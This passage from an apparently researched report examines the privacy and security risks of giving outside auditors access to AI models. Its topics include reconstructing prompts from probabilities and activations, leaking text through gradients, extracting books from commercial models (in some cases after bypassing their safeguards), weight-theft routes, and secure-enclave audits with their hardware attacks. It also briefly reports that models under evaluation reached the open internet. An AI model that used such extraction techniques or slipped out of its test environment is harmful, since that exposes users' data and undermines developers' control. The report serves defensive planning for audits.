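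The team then trained a small model to reconstruct prompts for Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, from a single complete list of probabilities. The prompts were at most 64 tokens long. The small model reconstructed 27% of them exactly, and its guesses scored 78 out of 100 on a measure of how many tokens matched. For the version of Llama-2 that Meta tuned for chat, the figures were 23% and 76. A similar model given only the chat version's written answer reconstructed no prompts exactly but still scored 65. So an answer alone reveals much of a prompt's wording, and the probabilities add enough to make exact recovery possible.

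The method worked less well on prompts unlike those in its training set, recovering only 6% to 11% exactly in two such collections. Asking the untuned Llama-2 to reveal its prompt was easier and required no probabilities. The best of 20 ready-made requests recovered about 37% of prompts exactly, but none of the 20 requests recovered an exact prompt from the chat version.

Nazir and Finlayson (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities for several tokens in a row to recover prompts. They recovered the exact prompt 2 to 3.5 times as often as earlier methods, in one case 60% of the time instead of 17%. The softmax bottleneck, which exposed the last layer of OpenAI's models, also helped by letting them compress each list of probabilities without losing information.

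Other researchers are trying to recover prompts without using output probabilities. The attacker in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) sees only text answers but has the model's weights. *PTP* (2026) aims to reconstruct prompts from a black-box model's answers alone. It defines success as finding a prompt that would make the model respond similarly, so a successful attack needn't reveal the user's actual words.

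This matters little in most audits because the auditor wrote the prompt. It matters more when the prompt includes text the auditor can't see, such as the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation, though Charnock and colleagues would have developers tell auditors about those at AL1 anyway. The risk would be more serious if a developer gave auditors a log of customers' conversations with the text removed but the probabilities left in.

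### Activations as a copy of the prompt

There is now a proof that activations lose nothing of the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, showed that in a standard language model two different prompts practically never produce the same final vector:

if *s* ≠ *s′*, then *r*(*s*) ≠ *r*(*s′*)

Here *s* and *s′* are prompts, and *r* is the vector at the last token after the last layer. The proof relies on the model being made up of smooth functions. Two prompts could share a vector only if the weights took very particular values. Random starting weights have zero probability of taking such values, and ordinary training doesn't move the weights there either.

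Computers round their numbers, so the proof doesn't fully guarantee the result in practice. The team therefore compared the vectors for 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, in several open models, and found no two identical. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was about 1,000 times further apart than the team's threshold for counting two vectors as identical.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because several of their steps can turn different inputs into the same output. The two claims are compatible because a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are far fewer prompts to tell apart than vectors a layer could receive.

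Nikolaou and colleagues extracted this information in practice, using the activations at every token position in one layer. They also needed to run the model themselves to check guesses against the recorded activations. The table shows their results, all obtained on a single graphics processor.

| Model | Test prompts | Tokens recovered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 prompts of 20 tokens | 100% | 28 seconds |
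| Mistral-7B | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 112 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 prompts of 10 tokens | 100% | 549 seconds |

One in ten of the GPT-2 prompts was a random string of tokens, so the method didn't depend on guessing plausible sentences. It also worked on the two larger models with their weights rounded to four bits, so it tolerated some imprecision. But the prompts were short and the models were small. The team left for future work the harder problem of efficiently recovering a prompt from the last vector alone, although the proof implies that this vector contains the necessary information.

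An auditor who types a prompt and looks at the resulting activations learns nothing about anyone else's text. But auditors have good reasons to want activations from real conversations. For example, they might want to measure how often a probe for deception raises a false alarm in ordinary use, which they can't do with their own test prompts. If the developer handed over those activations with the text removed, an auditor who could also run the model, or a hacker who took over the auditor's account, might be able to reconstruct what users had written.

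Nikolaou and colleagues call activations "the prompt in disguise" and argue that data-protection law should treat them as it treats prompts. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's weights are not personal data, because training transforms the data into abstract mathematical representations. Whether or not that is right about weights, it doesn't apply to activations, which the model computes from one person's text and which preserve that text. A developer that promises to delete a conversation should therefore delete its activations too, and only people allowed to read a conversation should receive its activations.

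### Gradients and the text behind them

In the model with a single weight, the gradient with respect to the weight was simply the input. Something similar holds for a layer of a real model:

gradient for the layer's weights = sum over all tokens of (input vector × error signal)

The error signal measures how the model's error would change if the layer's output for that token changed. The gradient is therefore a mixture of the input vectors, and the text is at risk if someone can separate them.

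This risk first drew attention in federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train one model together without pooling their records. Each computes gradients on its own data and sends only these to a central server. *DAGER* (2024) introduced a method that could often let the server reconstruct the text exactly. With Llama-2 7B, the method recovered more than 98% of the words from batches of 128 short texts, taking over two hours per batch. It did as well on a Llama model with 70 billion weights when given one text at a time. It also recovered about 94% to 95% of the words from fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights.

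Exact recovery is possible only when the batch contains fewer tokens than each of the model's vectors has numbers. With more tokens, they can no longer be uniquely determined from the mixture. GPT-2's vectors have 768 numbers, and the method recovered 98% of the words from 32 film reviews, 3% from 64 and none from 128. Llama-2 7B leaked more because its vectors have 4,096 numbers. BERT, which reads text in both directions, was harder to attack, and the method recovered only 37% of the words from eight reviews.

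Companies usually pre-train large models on batches of millions of tokens, so a gradient summed over a batch should be much safer to share than gradients for single examples or small fine-tuning batches. The server in these tests also had the model's weights, which most auditors wouldn't have. But the tests included no defences, and *DAGER* leaves testing against defences such as differential privacy to future work.

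An auditor who supplies a text and asks for its gradient already has everything this kind of attack could recover. Auditors supply the text in most uses of gradients, including searches for prompts that break a model's safeguards. But if the developer computes a gradient on its own data, sharing it could reveal that data. For example, an auditor investigating why a model learned to cheat might ask for the gradients on individual training examples, to see which ones pushed the model that way. The developer should be as careful with those gradients as with the examples themselves.

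### Training text in ordinary answers

Models sometimes reproduce their training text in answers that any customer can get. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). They saw only the models' text answers, not logits or other internal signals. The table shows their best results for the first Harry Potter novel.

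| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost | Did the team have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

The costs exclude the attempts to bypass safeguards, which were cheap. The shares include only near-exact passages of at least 100 words in the right order, which a model could hardly produce by chance. As a check, the team tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, long after all four models' training cutoffs, and none of the models could continue it.

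These results are close to the best case for extraction, because the team mostly picked books that an earlier study found an open Llama model had memorised heavily. Even so, most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Each figure comes from one run, and the settings differed for each model, so the table doesn't show which model leaks most in general.

The team also had to know which book it was looking for and supply its opening words. Anyone can buy a copy of Harry Potter, and its text appears in many places online. A private letter that appeared once in the training data would probably be much harder to extract, but nobody would know to look for it, so this kind of test can't rule out that it could be extracted.

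### What internal signals add

Membership inference can reveal only whether a given text was in the training set. The classic test of whether internal access helps used image classifiers. In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) tried to tell which photographs several classifiers had been trained on. For one of them, DenseNet, they were right 54.5% of the time using only its outputs, compared with 50% for guessing. Using gradients with respect to the weights, they were right 74.3% of the time. Training pushes the gradient for each training example towards zero, so a small gradient suggests that the network was trained on the example.

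Activations added nothing to the attack's accuracy. On another network, AlexNet, the attack was 74.6% accurate using the outputs alone, and equally accurate using the last three layers combined. Gradients raised this only to about 75%, so they don't help as much on every network as they did on DenseNet. Even at 74.3% accuracy on DenseNet, the attack was wrong for about one photograph in four. The attacker also started with a list of half the training set, and without it the accuracy on DenseNet was 71.2%.

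Language models are harder targets, partly because companies often train them on each text only once. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights to test one of the strongest known attacks (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). The attack compares the target's error on a text with the errors of other models, only some of which were trained on that text. The main tests used 128 of these comparison models, and training that many would be far too expensive for a frontier model.

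The team measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack gives a higher score to a random text from the training set than to a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Under realistic training conditions, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, and for the largest model it was 0.553. It rose to 0.797 for a model with 140 million weights that went through its training data ten times, so repetition increases the risk. Some earlier studies had reported about 0.8 for ordinary language models, but they took their outside texts from after the model's cutoff date, so the attacks may have detected how recent a text was.

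An attack's average performance doesn't show whether it gets a few confident results right, and those matter most in a dispute over one document. Hayes and colleagues therefore looked at the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be in the training set of another model with 140 million weights. The attack was right about 713 of them and wrong about 287. About 7 million texts were in the training set and another 7 million were outside it. If the ranking covered all 14 million, the false-positive rate was only about 1 in 24,000, but the attack found only about 1 in 10,000 of the texts in the training set.

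Correctly identifying a text didn't mean that anyone could extract it. For the most exposed of the 713, an attacker would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to produce it.

This attack needed only the model's error on a given text, which anyone with the log-probabilities of the text's tokens can calculate. OpenAI's customers no longer get these for their own prompts, so an auditor who does could run a membership test that customers can't run in this form. On this evidence, the test wouldn't be very reliable. But the attack didn't use activations or gradients, so its poor reliability doesn't rule out a stronger white-box attack on language models.

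Weights can also give hints about training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires a model's weights from both before and after fine-tuning. It searches public text for documents that would have changed the weights in a similar way. In one test, a small GPT-2 model trained on 1,000 of these documents sorted news stories into four topics with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the real data. The method did less well on film reviews, where accuracy was 64%, compared with 55% for random documents and 81% for the real data.

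The team found a usable substitute for the training data but did not recover the data itself. By the team's own measures, the chosen documents resembled the real ones only slightly more than random documents did, although the results suggest that the method could locate real training text if the public collection contained any. An auditor whose analyses run on the developer's servers would have neither set of weights, so this kind of leak is mainly a further consequence of losing the weights.

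### Evidence for an auditor, and a leak

Auditors may want to run these attacks. Tlaie and Farrell include membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training samples among the tests outside evaluators could run to check whether a model complies with privacy law. If such a test succeeds, the auditor has shown that the model exposes someone's record, but has also obtained the record or learned that it was in the training data.

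The same tests matter in copyright cases. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the judges in two American cases noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. A German court found that both the reproduced text and the memorised text inside the model can infringe copyright, though that ruling was under appeal when the paper came out. An auditor who extracted long passages could therefore hold valuable evidence for people suing the developer. This gives the developer a reason to limit access that is unrelated to the security of its weights, and it may be a motive even when the company cites security.

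If a model outputs thousands of words of near-exact text, that is very hard to explain unless the model learned from that text. A membership score is much weaker evidence of whether any single document was in the training data. To check for particular records, an auditor would usually do better to watch the developer search the training data for them. The search could give a definite answer for exact copies, and the auditor would see only a yes or no for each record.

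The table below shows whose data each signal can expose, and whether customers of closed models already receive the signal.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Whose data it is | Do customers get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Memorised training text | Authors, and anyone whose details are in the training data | Yes |
| Log-probabilities for the next token | Hidden parts of the current prompt | The developer, or the user who wrote the prompt | From some companies, usually for the top 20 tokens |
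| Log-probabilities for a text the auditor supplies | Weak evidence that the text was in the training set | The text's author, or the people it describes | Not from OpenAI since 2023 |
| Activations | The current prompt, possibly in full | Whoever wrote it: the auditor, a user or the developer | No |
| Weight gradients on a text the auditor supplies | Whether the text was in the training set, tested here only on image classifiers | The text's author, or the people it describes | No |
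| Weight gradients on the developer's data | The text in the batch, if the batch is small | Authors, users or others whose text the developer used | No |
| Weights from before and after fine-tuning | Public text similar to the fine-tuning data | The developer and its data suppliers | No |

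## How an audit could expose the weights file itself

The attacks on weights described so far work backwards from what a model returns. A thief who can copy the weights file doesn't need to do this. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and only two, model extraction and distillation, rely on what the model returns. The other 36 involve things such as software flaws, stolen passwords, suppliers, buildings and people.

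An audit can make some ways of stealing the weights file easier, even if the auditor never sees an activation, because it gives outsiders accounts on sensitive systems. The risk to the file depends mostly on what those accounts can access.

### Routes to the file

RAND drew up its list from published sources and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. It kept a route if it found a real attack of that kind, or if enough of the experts thought the route likely or knew of examples that weren't public. Many of the routes, such as outdated software, are problems for any company.

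An audit could expose the weights file in several ways, including through suppliers with access to information, people whose access the company has approved, stolen login details, badly configured systems, and extra copies of sensitive data in less secure places. An audit adds an outside organisation, new accounts and often a new computing environment. If the developer sends the auditor the weights, it also creates a second copy of the file on machines it doesn't control.

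The experts scored how feasible each route was for five groups of attackers, from amateurs to the most capable states. These scores are for an average technology company with basic security, so they don't measure the odds of a theft from a leading AI company. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk. They also agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific routes, including extraction and distillation, was very uncertain.

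RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 most operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for audits because SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and an auditor with an account is in much the same position as an employee. At SL3, the company cuts the number of people with access to the weights and lets them use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. It also limits how many queries one account can send, and it expects its suppliers' security to match its own. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave.

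RAND says that most uses of a model don't require reading the whole weights file. Audits don't either, since every white-box technique that Casper and colleagues compared also works when the weights stay with the developer. Meeting SL3 therefore needn't limit an auditor much. But RAND offers its levels as benchmarks rather than a complete standard, so a company that claims to meet SL3 is relying on its own judgement, not a certificate.

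### How RUSI's experts rated the risks of an audit

RAND's list covers theft by anyone. Hurel and colleagues look specifically at the access that closed-model developers give to evaluation companies and independent researchers, and leave out access for regulators and law enforcement. They divide the risks into seven categories:

- **Model theft:** someone acquires a working copy of the model, by copying the weights or by distillation.
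- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for instance by planting a backdoor.
- **Safety bypass:** someone gets around the safeguards without altering the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** a mistake or weak protection reveals sensitive information.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker obtains and uses an evaluator's login details.
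- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access stays open after the agreed period, and someone exploits it.

The last two categories can lead to any of the others. Hurel and colleagues also track an eighth item, weaponisation, but treat it as a possible outcome of the rest.

The Access–Risk Matrix was developed through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and through consultations with individual experts. In all, 39 people took part, including AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists and staff from AI companies. Participants commented on drafts between the workshops, and some reviewed the paper in early 2026 along with other specialists.

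A rating is high if the access is a main mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. It is medium if the access helps meaningfully, and low if it helps only indirectly or to a limited extent. The ratings don't estimate how often attacks will happen. The table gives the ratings for the seven categories, with a dash where the category doesn't apply.

| What the auditor can access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
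|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals (read) | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals (write) | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
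| Connected tools and environment | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access to a model's internals is the riskiest kind, because it lets someone change how the model behaves. This category includes fine-tuning, which did well in the sandbagging game. They consider queries and evaluation data the least risky overall, although their table gives each of these at least one high rating and gives configuration none.

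### Model internals compared with servers and logins

In the matrix, read access to a model's internals is the only kind of access rated high for theft. Access to the computing infrastructure is rated medium. The high rating reflects the direct copying of weights, which the matrix groups with activations. It doesn't mean that an auditor who reads activations is a bigger threat to the weights than one who can log in to the servers.

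Infrastructure gets only a medium rating here, even though it includes the machines that hold the weights file, because Hurel and colleagues consider only side-channel attacks in this cell. These attacks infer secrets from clues such as a machine's timing or power use. Stolen logins for the same machines count under credential compromise, where infrastructure gets a high rating. Infrastructure also gets a high rating for access persistence, because access at this level is the hardest to detect and revoke.

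A developer therefore has to read the theft and credential columns together. Suppose one auditor can read every activation through an account with no connection to the stored weights, while another sees only text but has an administrator's login for the servers. The second auditor poses the greater risk to the weights file, even though the first has far more white-box access in the usual sense.

The ratings are fairly weak evidence for any particular audit. Hurel and colleagues call them "indicative rather than conclusive" and say that some of the threats are hypothetical, partly because companies disclose few incidents. They use citations in the matrix to show how well supported each risk is, but the infrastructure row and the columns for credential compromise and access persistence have none. The ratings that matter most for the weights file therefore rest on the experts' judgement. Each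 cell also has only one rating, which doesn't show how much the experts disagreed.

Google supported the project financially or otherwise, and the paper includes a disclaimer that its views may not be Google's. Google develops frontier models, so it could cite high ratings as a reason to refuse access. However, evaluators also took part in the workshops, and the paper argues against blanket restrictions.

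### Cases of leaked or misused access

Meta's LLaMA is still the clearest case of weights leaking after a developer shared them with outside researchers. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The second involved the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

Other public cases exposed something less than the weights. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that a contractor for Anthropic had left a folder open to anyone. According to Hurel and colleagues, the folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, and there was no evidence that anyone had misused it. They cite the case as an example of access persistence, but it fits accidental exposure better, since the problem was a misconfigured folder and not an account left active after it was no longer needed.

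A more serious case in April 2026 involved Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model discussed earlier. Anthropic had withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities, as The Next Web reported, and announced on 7 April that selected organisations could use it. A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorised access the same day, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

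The group got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) reported that information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI, also played a part, so a leak at one supplier apparently contributed to a breach at another. The group used the model regularly, though reportedly not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later.

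Anthropic said it was investigating access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web, the company had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The reports describe people using the model and don't mention any copying of weights. Unauthorised use is still a real loss, particularly for a model that its developer considers too dangerous to sell freely, but the developer can end it by closing the accounts. If the vendor's environment had held the weights, or an account that could read them, the same breach could have let people copy the weights, and Anthropic couldn't have recalled the copies.

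No one involved in the 2025 and 2026 cases was reported to be a safety auditor. The cases are still relevant because auditors also use outside accounts, in environments that the developer may monitor less closely than its own. The cases can't show how often such access leads to incidents, since companies may not disclose them.

### Controls on accounts

Many of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend are standard practice in computer security. Auditors should log in with hardware keys, their accounts should give access only to what the audit requires, and their credentials should expire automatically. The developer should log sessions and review them. Against model theft in particular, they also recommend secure enclaves and computing environments that don't allow exports. When the audit ends, someone should work through a checklist to close every account.

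The paper makes the developer responsible for all the technical controls, while most of the procedural and contractual ones are shared. This suits small auditing organisations but may not be enough. A developer can require a hardware key to log in to its own systems, but it can't secure the laptop on which an auditor keeps transcripts. The table of controls also has no row for model manipulation, even though the matrix ranks write access as the riskiest kind. The closest recommendation, listed under safety bypass, is to isolate fine-tuning from other systems.

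Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The permission expires after a limited time. A thief who takes over one employee's account would therefore still need someone else's approval.

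Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and basic insiders, but not states that target the company specifically or "sophisticated" insiders. Sophisticated insiders include any insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The machines that compute activations are such systems, so an auditor who could log in to them directly would have the same kind of access as the insiders the protections don't cover, while an auditor who could only send requests through a restricted interface would not.

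Moving the audit to another company's servers doesn't remove the problem. Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have equivalent controls, including logs, separation from other systems and protection against their own insiders. An auditing organisation with a few dozen staff would probably struggle to meet these requirements, which is another reason to leave the weights where they are.

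### Limits on outbound data

Account controls can fail, so it helps to have a defence that still works after an intruder gets in. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold its weights. Weights are much larger than answers to customers, so copying them under this limit takes a long time. That gives security staff a chance to notice and block the transfer.

The arithmetic is simple:

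time to copy a file = size of the file ÷ rate at which data can leave

Transferring a 141 GB file would take about 39 hours at a limit of 1 MB per second and about 163 days at 10 KB per second. These limits are illustrations, and Anthropic's report gives no figures for the company's own limits.

In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. It expected to lower them over time until even an attacker who had broken into much of the system would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed. Introducing the limits also forced the company to find out what data normally left its systems, which made unusual transfers easier to spot. It may eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. RAND's SL4 goes further by enforcing the limit in hardware, which an intruder can't change just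 by taking over the software.

Limits on outbound connections also help in the environments where auditors run their tests, because the model being tested may try to use those connections. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet.

### Why raw activations should stay where they are

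An auditor who exports activations in bulk needs a much wider connection than one who exports text. Consider an open model with 80 layers, each with a vector of 8,192 numbers, and weights that take up 141 GB. If each number takes two bytes, the main vectors for a single token take up:

80 layers × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB

The number of tokens at which the exported activations are as large as the weights is then:

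141 GB ÷ 1.31 MB per token ≈ 108,000 tokens

That is about 81,000 words, the length of a novel. The table shows how much the total depends on what the auditor takes away. It assumes about four bytes per token of text and two bytes per probe score.

| What leaves the developer's servers | Size per token | Tokens needed to equal the weights in size |
|---|---|---|
| One probe score | 2 bytes | About 70 billion |
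| Text | About 4 bytes | About 35 billion |
| Activations from one layer | 16 KB | About 8.6 million |
| Activations from all 80 layers | 1.3 MB | About 108,000 |

An ordinary automated audit could easily exceed the figure in the last row. Under the assumption used earlier, testing one AuditBench tool might take 27,000 exchanges. At 500 tokens per exchange, the activations would fill more than 17 TB, about 125 times the size of the weights.

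Frontier models have larger weights, but they probably also produce more activations per token. Even a model with 1 TB of weights and no more activations per token than this one would reach the same point after about 763,000 tokens.

The size of exported activations affects where the developer can set its outbound limit, even though exports of equal size don't necessarily contain equal information. At 10 KB per second, an auditor could receive about 2,500 tokens of text each second, but would have to wait more than two minutes for the full activations of a single token. To make bulk exports of activations practical, the developer would have to raise the limit so far that it would do little to protect the weights.

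The auditor should therefore analyse raw activations on the developer's servers and take away only the results. This hinders many audits very little, because results such as a probe's scores can be sent over a low-bandwidth connection as easily as text. It is less convenient for exploratory work, in which researchers don't know in advance which activations they will want to look at again. The developer could store the activations on its own servers until the audit is finished, so that the auditor can return to them without exporting them.

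Outbound limits do much less to protect small secrets such as a model's architecture, because an auditor can memorize them. RAND makes this point about engineers.

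## Running an audit without handing over the model

If raw activations stay on the developer's servers, the auditor has to send a program or a set of prompts to run there and gets back only the results. Researchers have proposed or built several versions of this arrangement since 2022. The versions differ mainly in whom the auditor and the developer have to trust. In all of them, the results can still leak some information.

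The auditor often has secrets as well, such as test prompts that a developer could train its next model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods do particularly little to protect evaluators.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the general approach, in which a developer lets people use a model without giving them enough information to copy or modify it. Companies that sell access to models on their own servers already do this. Unlike a company that has given away the weights, they can change the rules later or withdraw access.

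Shevlane also suggested extending this to a model's internals. A researcher would write and upload a tool that automates the analysis, and the developer would run it on the model and send back the results. Shevlane left open how detailed the results could be before they helped someone rebuild the model.

This design poses little risk to the developer, as long as its engineers review the tool carefully before running it. The auditor has to trust the developer much more, because the developer sees all the auditor's prompts and methods and, if dishonest, could run the tool on a different model or alter the results. The design needs no special hardware, so it should work for a model of any size, and the main requirement is the engineers' time.

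Two non-profits, the research group EleutherAI and the privacy software developer OpenMined, worked together to show that outsiders could investigate a language model's non-public training data without the owner revealing sensitive information.

Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published safety research and interviewed researchers to find out what access they needed. They recommended research interfaces that offer logits, fine-tuning, stable versions of older models and families of related models. Researchers would get more sensitive access only as they earned more trust, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide each case. Bucknall and Trager left activations out of the recommended features because activations are sensitive and the methods that use them were still immature.

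They also wrote that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately infer the weights "without significant difficulty", but they cite no study for this. The claim goes well beyond the published attacks, which have recovered only small or synthetic transformers. Leaving activations out was still a reasonable choice in 2023, when auditors could do less with them.

### Remote analysis with NNsight and NDIF

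*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system for analysing open models remotely. NNsight is a programming tool, and NDIF (the National Deep Inference Fabric) is a shared computing service that keeps large models loaded.

A researcher writes an experiment in ordinary Python code. NNsight converts it into a list of operations to perform at particular points in the model's computation and sends the list to NDIF. The service performs these operations while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher marked for saving, so the researcher never has to download the weights. In one example, the researcher raises the activations of three neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and the model completes "The truth is the" with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The system also supports gradients and training.

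NDIF can run Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, by splitting it across many processors. The team's timing tests covered models of up to 66 billion weights. Communication with the service added roughly the same delay for models of every size tested. For models with at least 3 billion weights, NDIF was faster than loading the model for each experiment.

The team also compared NDIF with Petals, a system that sends activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then sends them back. NDIF was much faster at these experiments because it edited the activations on the server and returned only a final measurement. Keeping activations on the server can therefore help the auditor as well as the developer.

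Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF for models that anyone can download, so they have little reason to restrict what researchers save. Researchers start by downloading a copy of the model's structure without its weights. A company that adapted the system for a closed model would have to hide the architecture and limit the size of the saved values. Checking a list of known operations should at least be easier than checking an arbitrary program. The team thinks companies could meet their security needs this way, but NDIF offers no closed models.

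The auditor would also lose the ability to check results independently. Anyone who doubts a result on an open model can download the model and repeat the experiment. With a closed model, the auditor has to take the developer's word that the operations ran on the right model.

### Secure enclaves

Secure enclaves replace some of this trust in people with trust in hardware. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. It also uses a secret key to sign a fingerprint of the software in the enclave. This signature, called an attestation, lets both sides check what software is running before they upload anything.

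*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes an audit that uses OpenMined's PySyft library. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator prepares test prompts and evaluation code. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. Both check its attestation, upload their material and approve the code that will run. The host's only special power is the ability to switch the enclave off.

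Both sides get whatever the approved code outputs. If they approved a program that prints the weights, the evaluator would receive them. So the developer still has to review the evaluator's code, which is harder if the evaluator has hidden parts of it.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports a small 2024 trial involving OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The participants used an Nvidia H100 AI processor and substituted harmless material for the real secrets: the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. The participants spent the rest setting up the computation and agreeing to it, even though they were all on the same call.

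Trask and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 5% for the processor's enclave mode. Their trial left the model's architecture visible, and they suggest using NNsight to hide it. They also warn that when a large model runs on many processors, the timing of messages between them could reveal proprietary information.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for an enclave to produce an audit result that the public can check. The enclave runs a benchmark and publishes a single overall score, along with fingerprints of the model and the test. Customers can later verify that the model answering them is the one that received that score.

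Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B in an Amazon enclave. The enclave couldn't use a graphics processor and had little memory, so the team rounded the weights to four bits. The table compares this setup with the same model outside an enclave.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor, four-bit weights | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor without an enclave, four-bit weights | 2.04 | $2.61 |
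| Graphics processor without an enclave, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. (The paper gives 21.7 times for the graphics processor comparison, but that figure matches an ordinary processor without an enclave.) At the enclave's speed, an automated audit of 27,000 exchanges of 500 tokens each would take one machine about 85 days but cost less than $800. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times.

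Rounding the weights also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge, from 58.9% for the 16-bit version to 51.4% for the version in the enclave. In an audit of dangerous capabilities, a drop like this could make the model look safer than it is.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test on a commercial model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, running in enclaves with graphics processors on Google's cloud. AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

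These pilots are much better evidence than the 2024 trial that companies will trust enclaves with valuable material. But Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and the company had released this version the year before. The two announcements describe prompts and responses but don't mention activations, running times or costs. So the pilots show that an enclave can protect a black-box audit of a closed model. The same hardware could run a white-box analysis if both sides approved the code.

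NIST has announced a collaboration with OpenMined on privacy-preserving evaluations, and Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have studied how to run Anthropic's models in enclaves.

### The 2025 attack on enclave hardware

In October 2025 researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, named after "trusted execution environment", another term for an enclave. SecurityWeek reported that it broke the protections of enclaves on Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server to install a small device, as well as control of its operating system. A dishonest technician or the machine's owner could meet these conditions, but someone who can reach the server only over the internet could not.

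The researchers extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). An attacker with a stolen key can make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. The researchers also showed that stolen keys undermine Nvidia's graphics-processor protections, which rely partly on Intel's or AMD's. OpenMined's 2024 trial used AMD and Nvidia technology of this kind.

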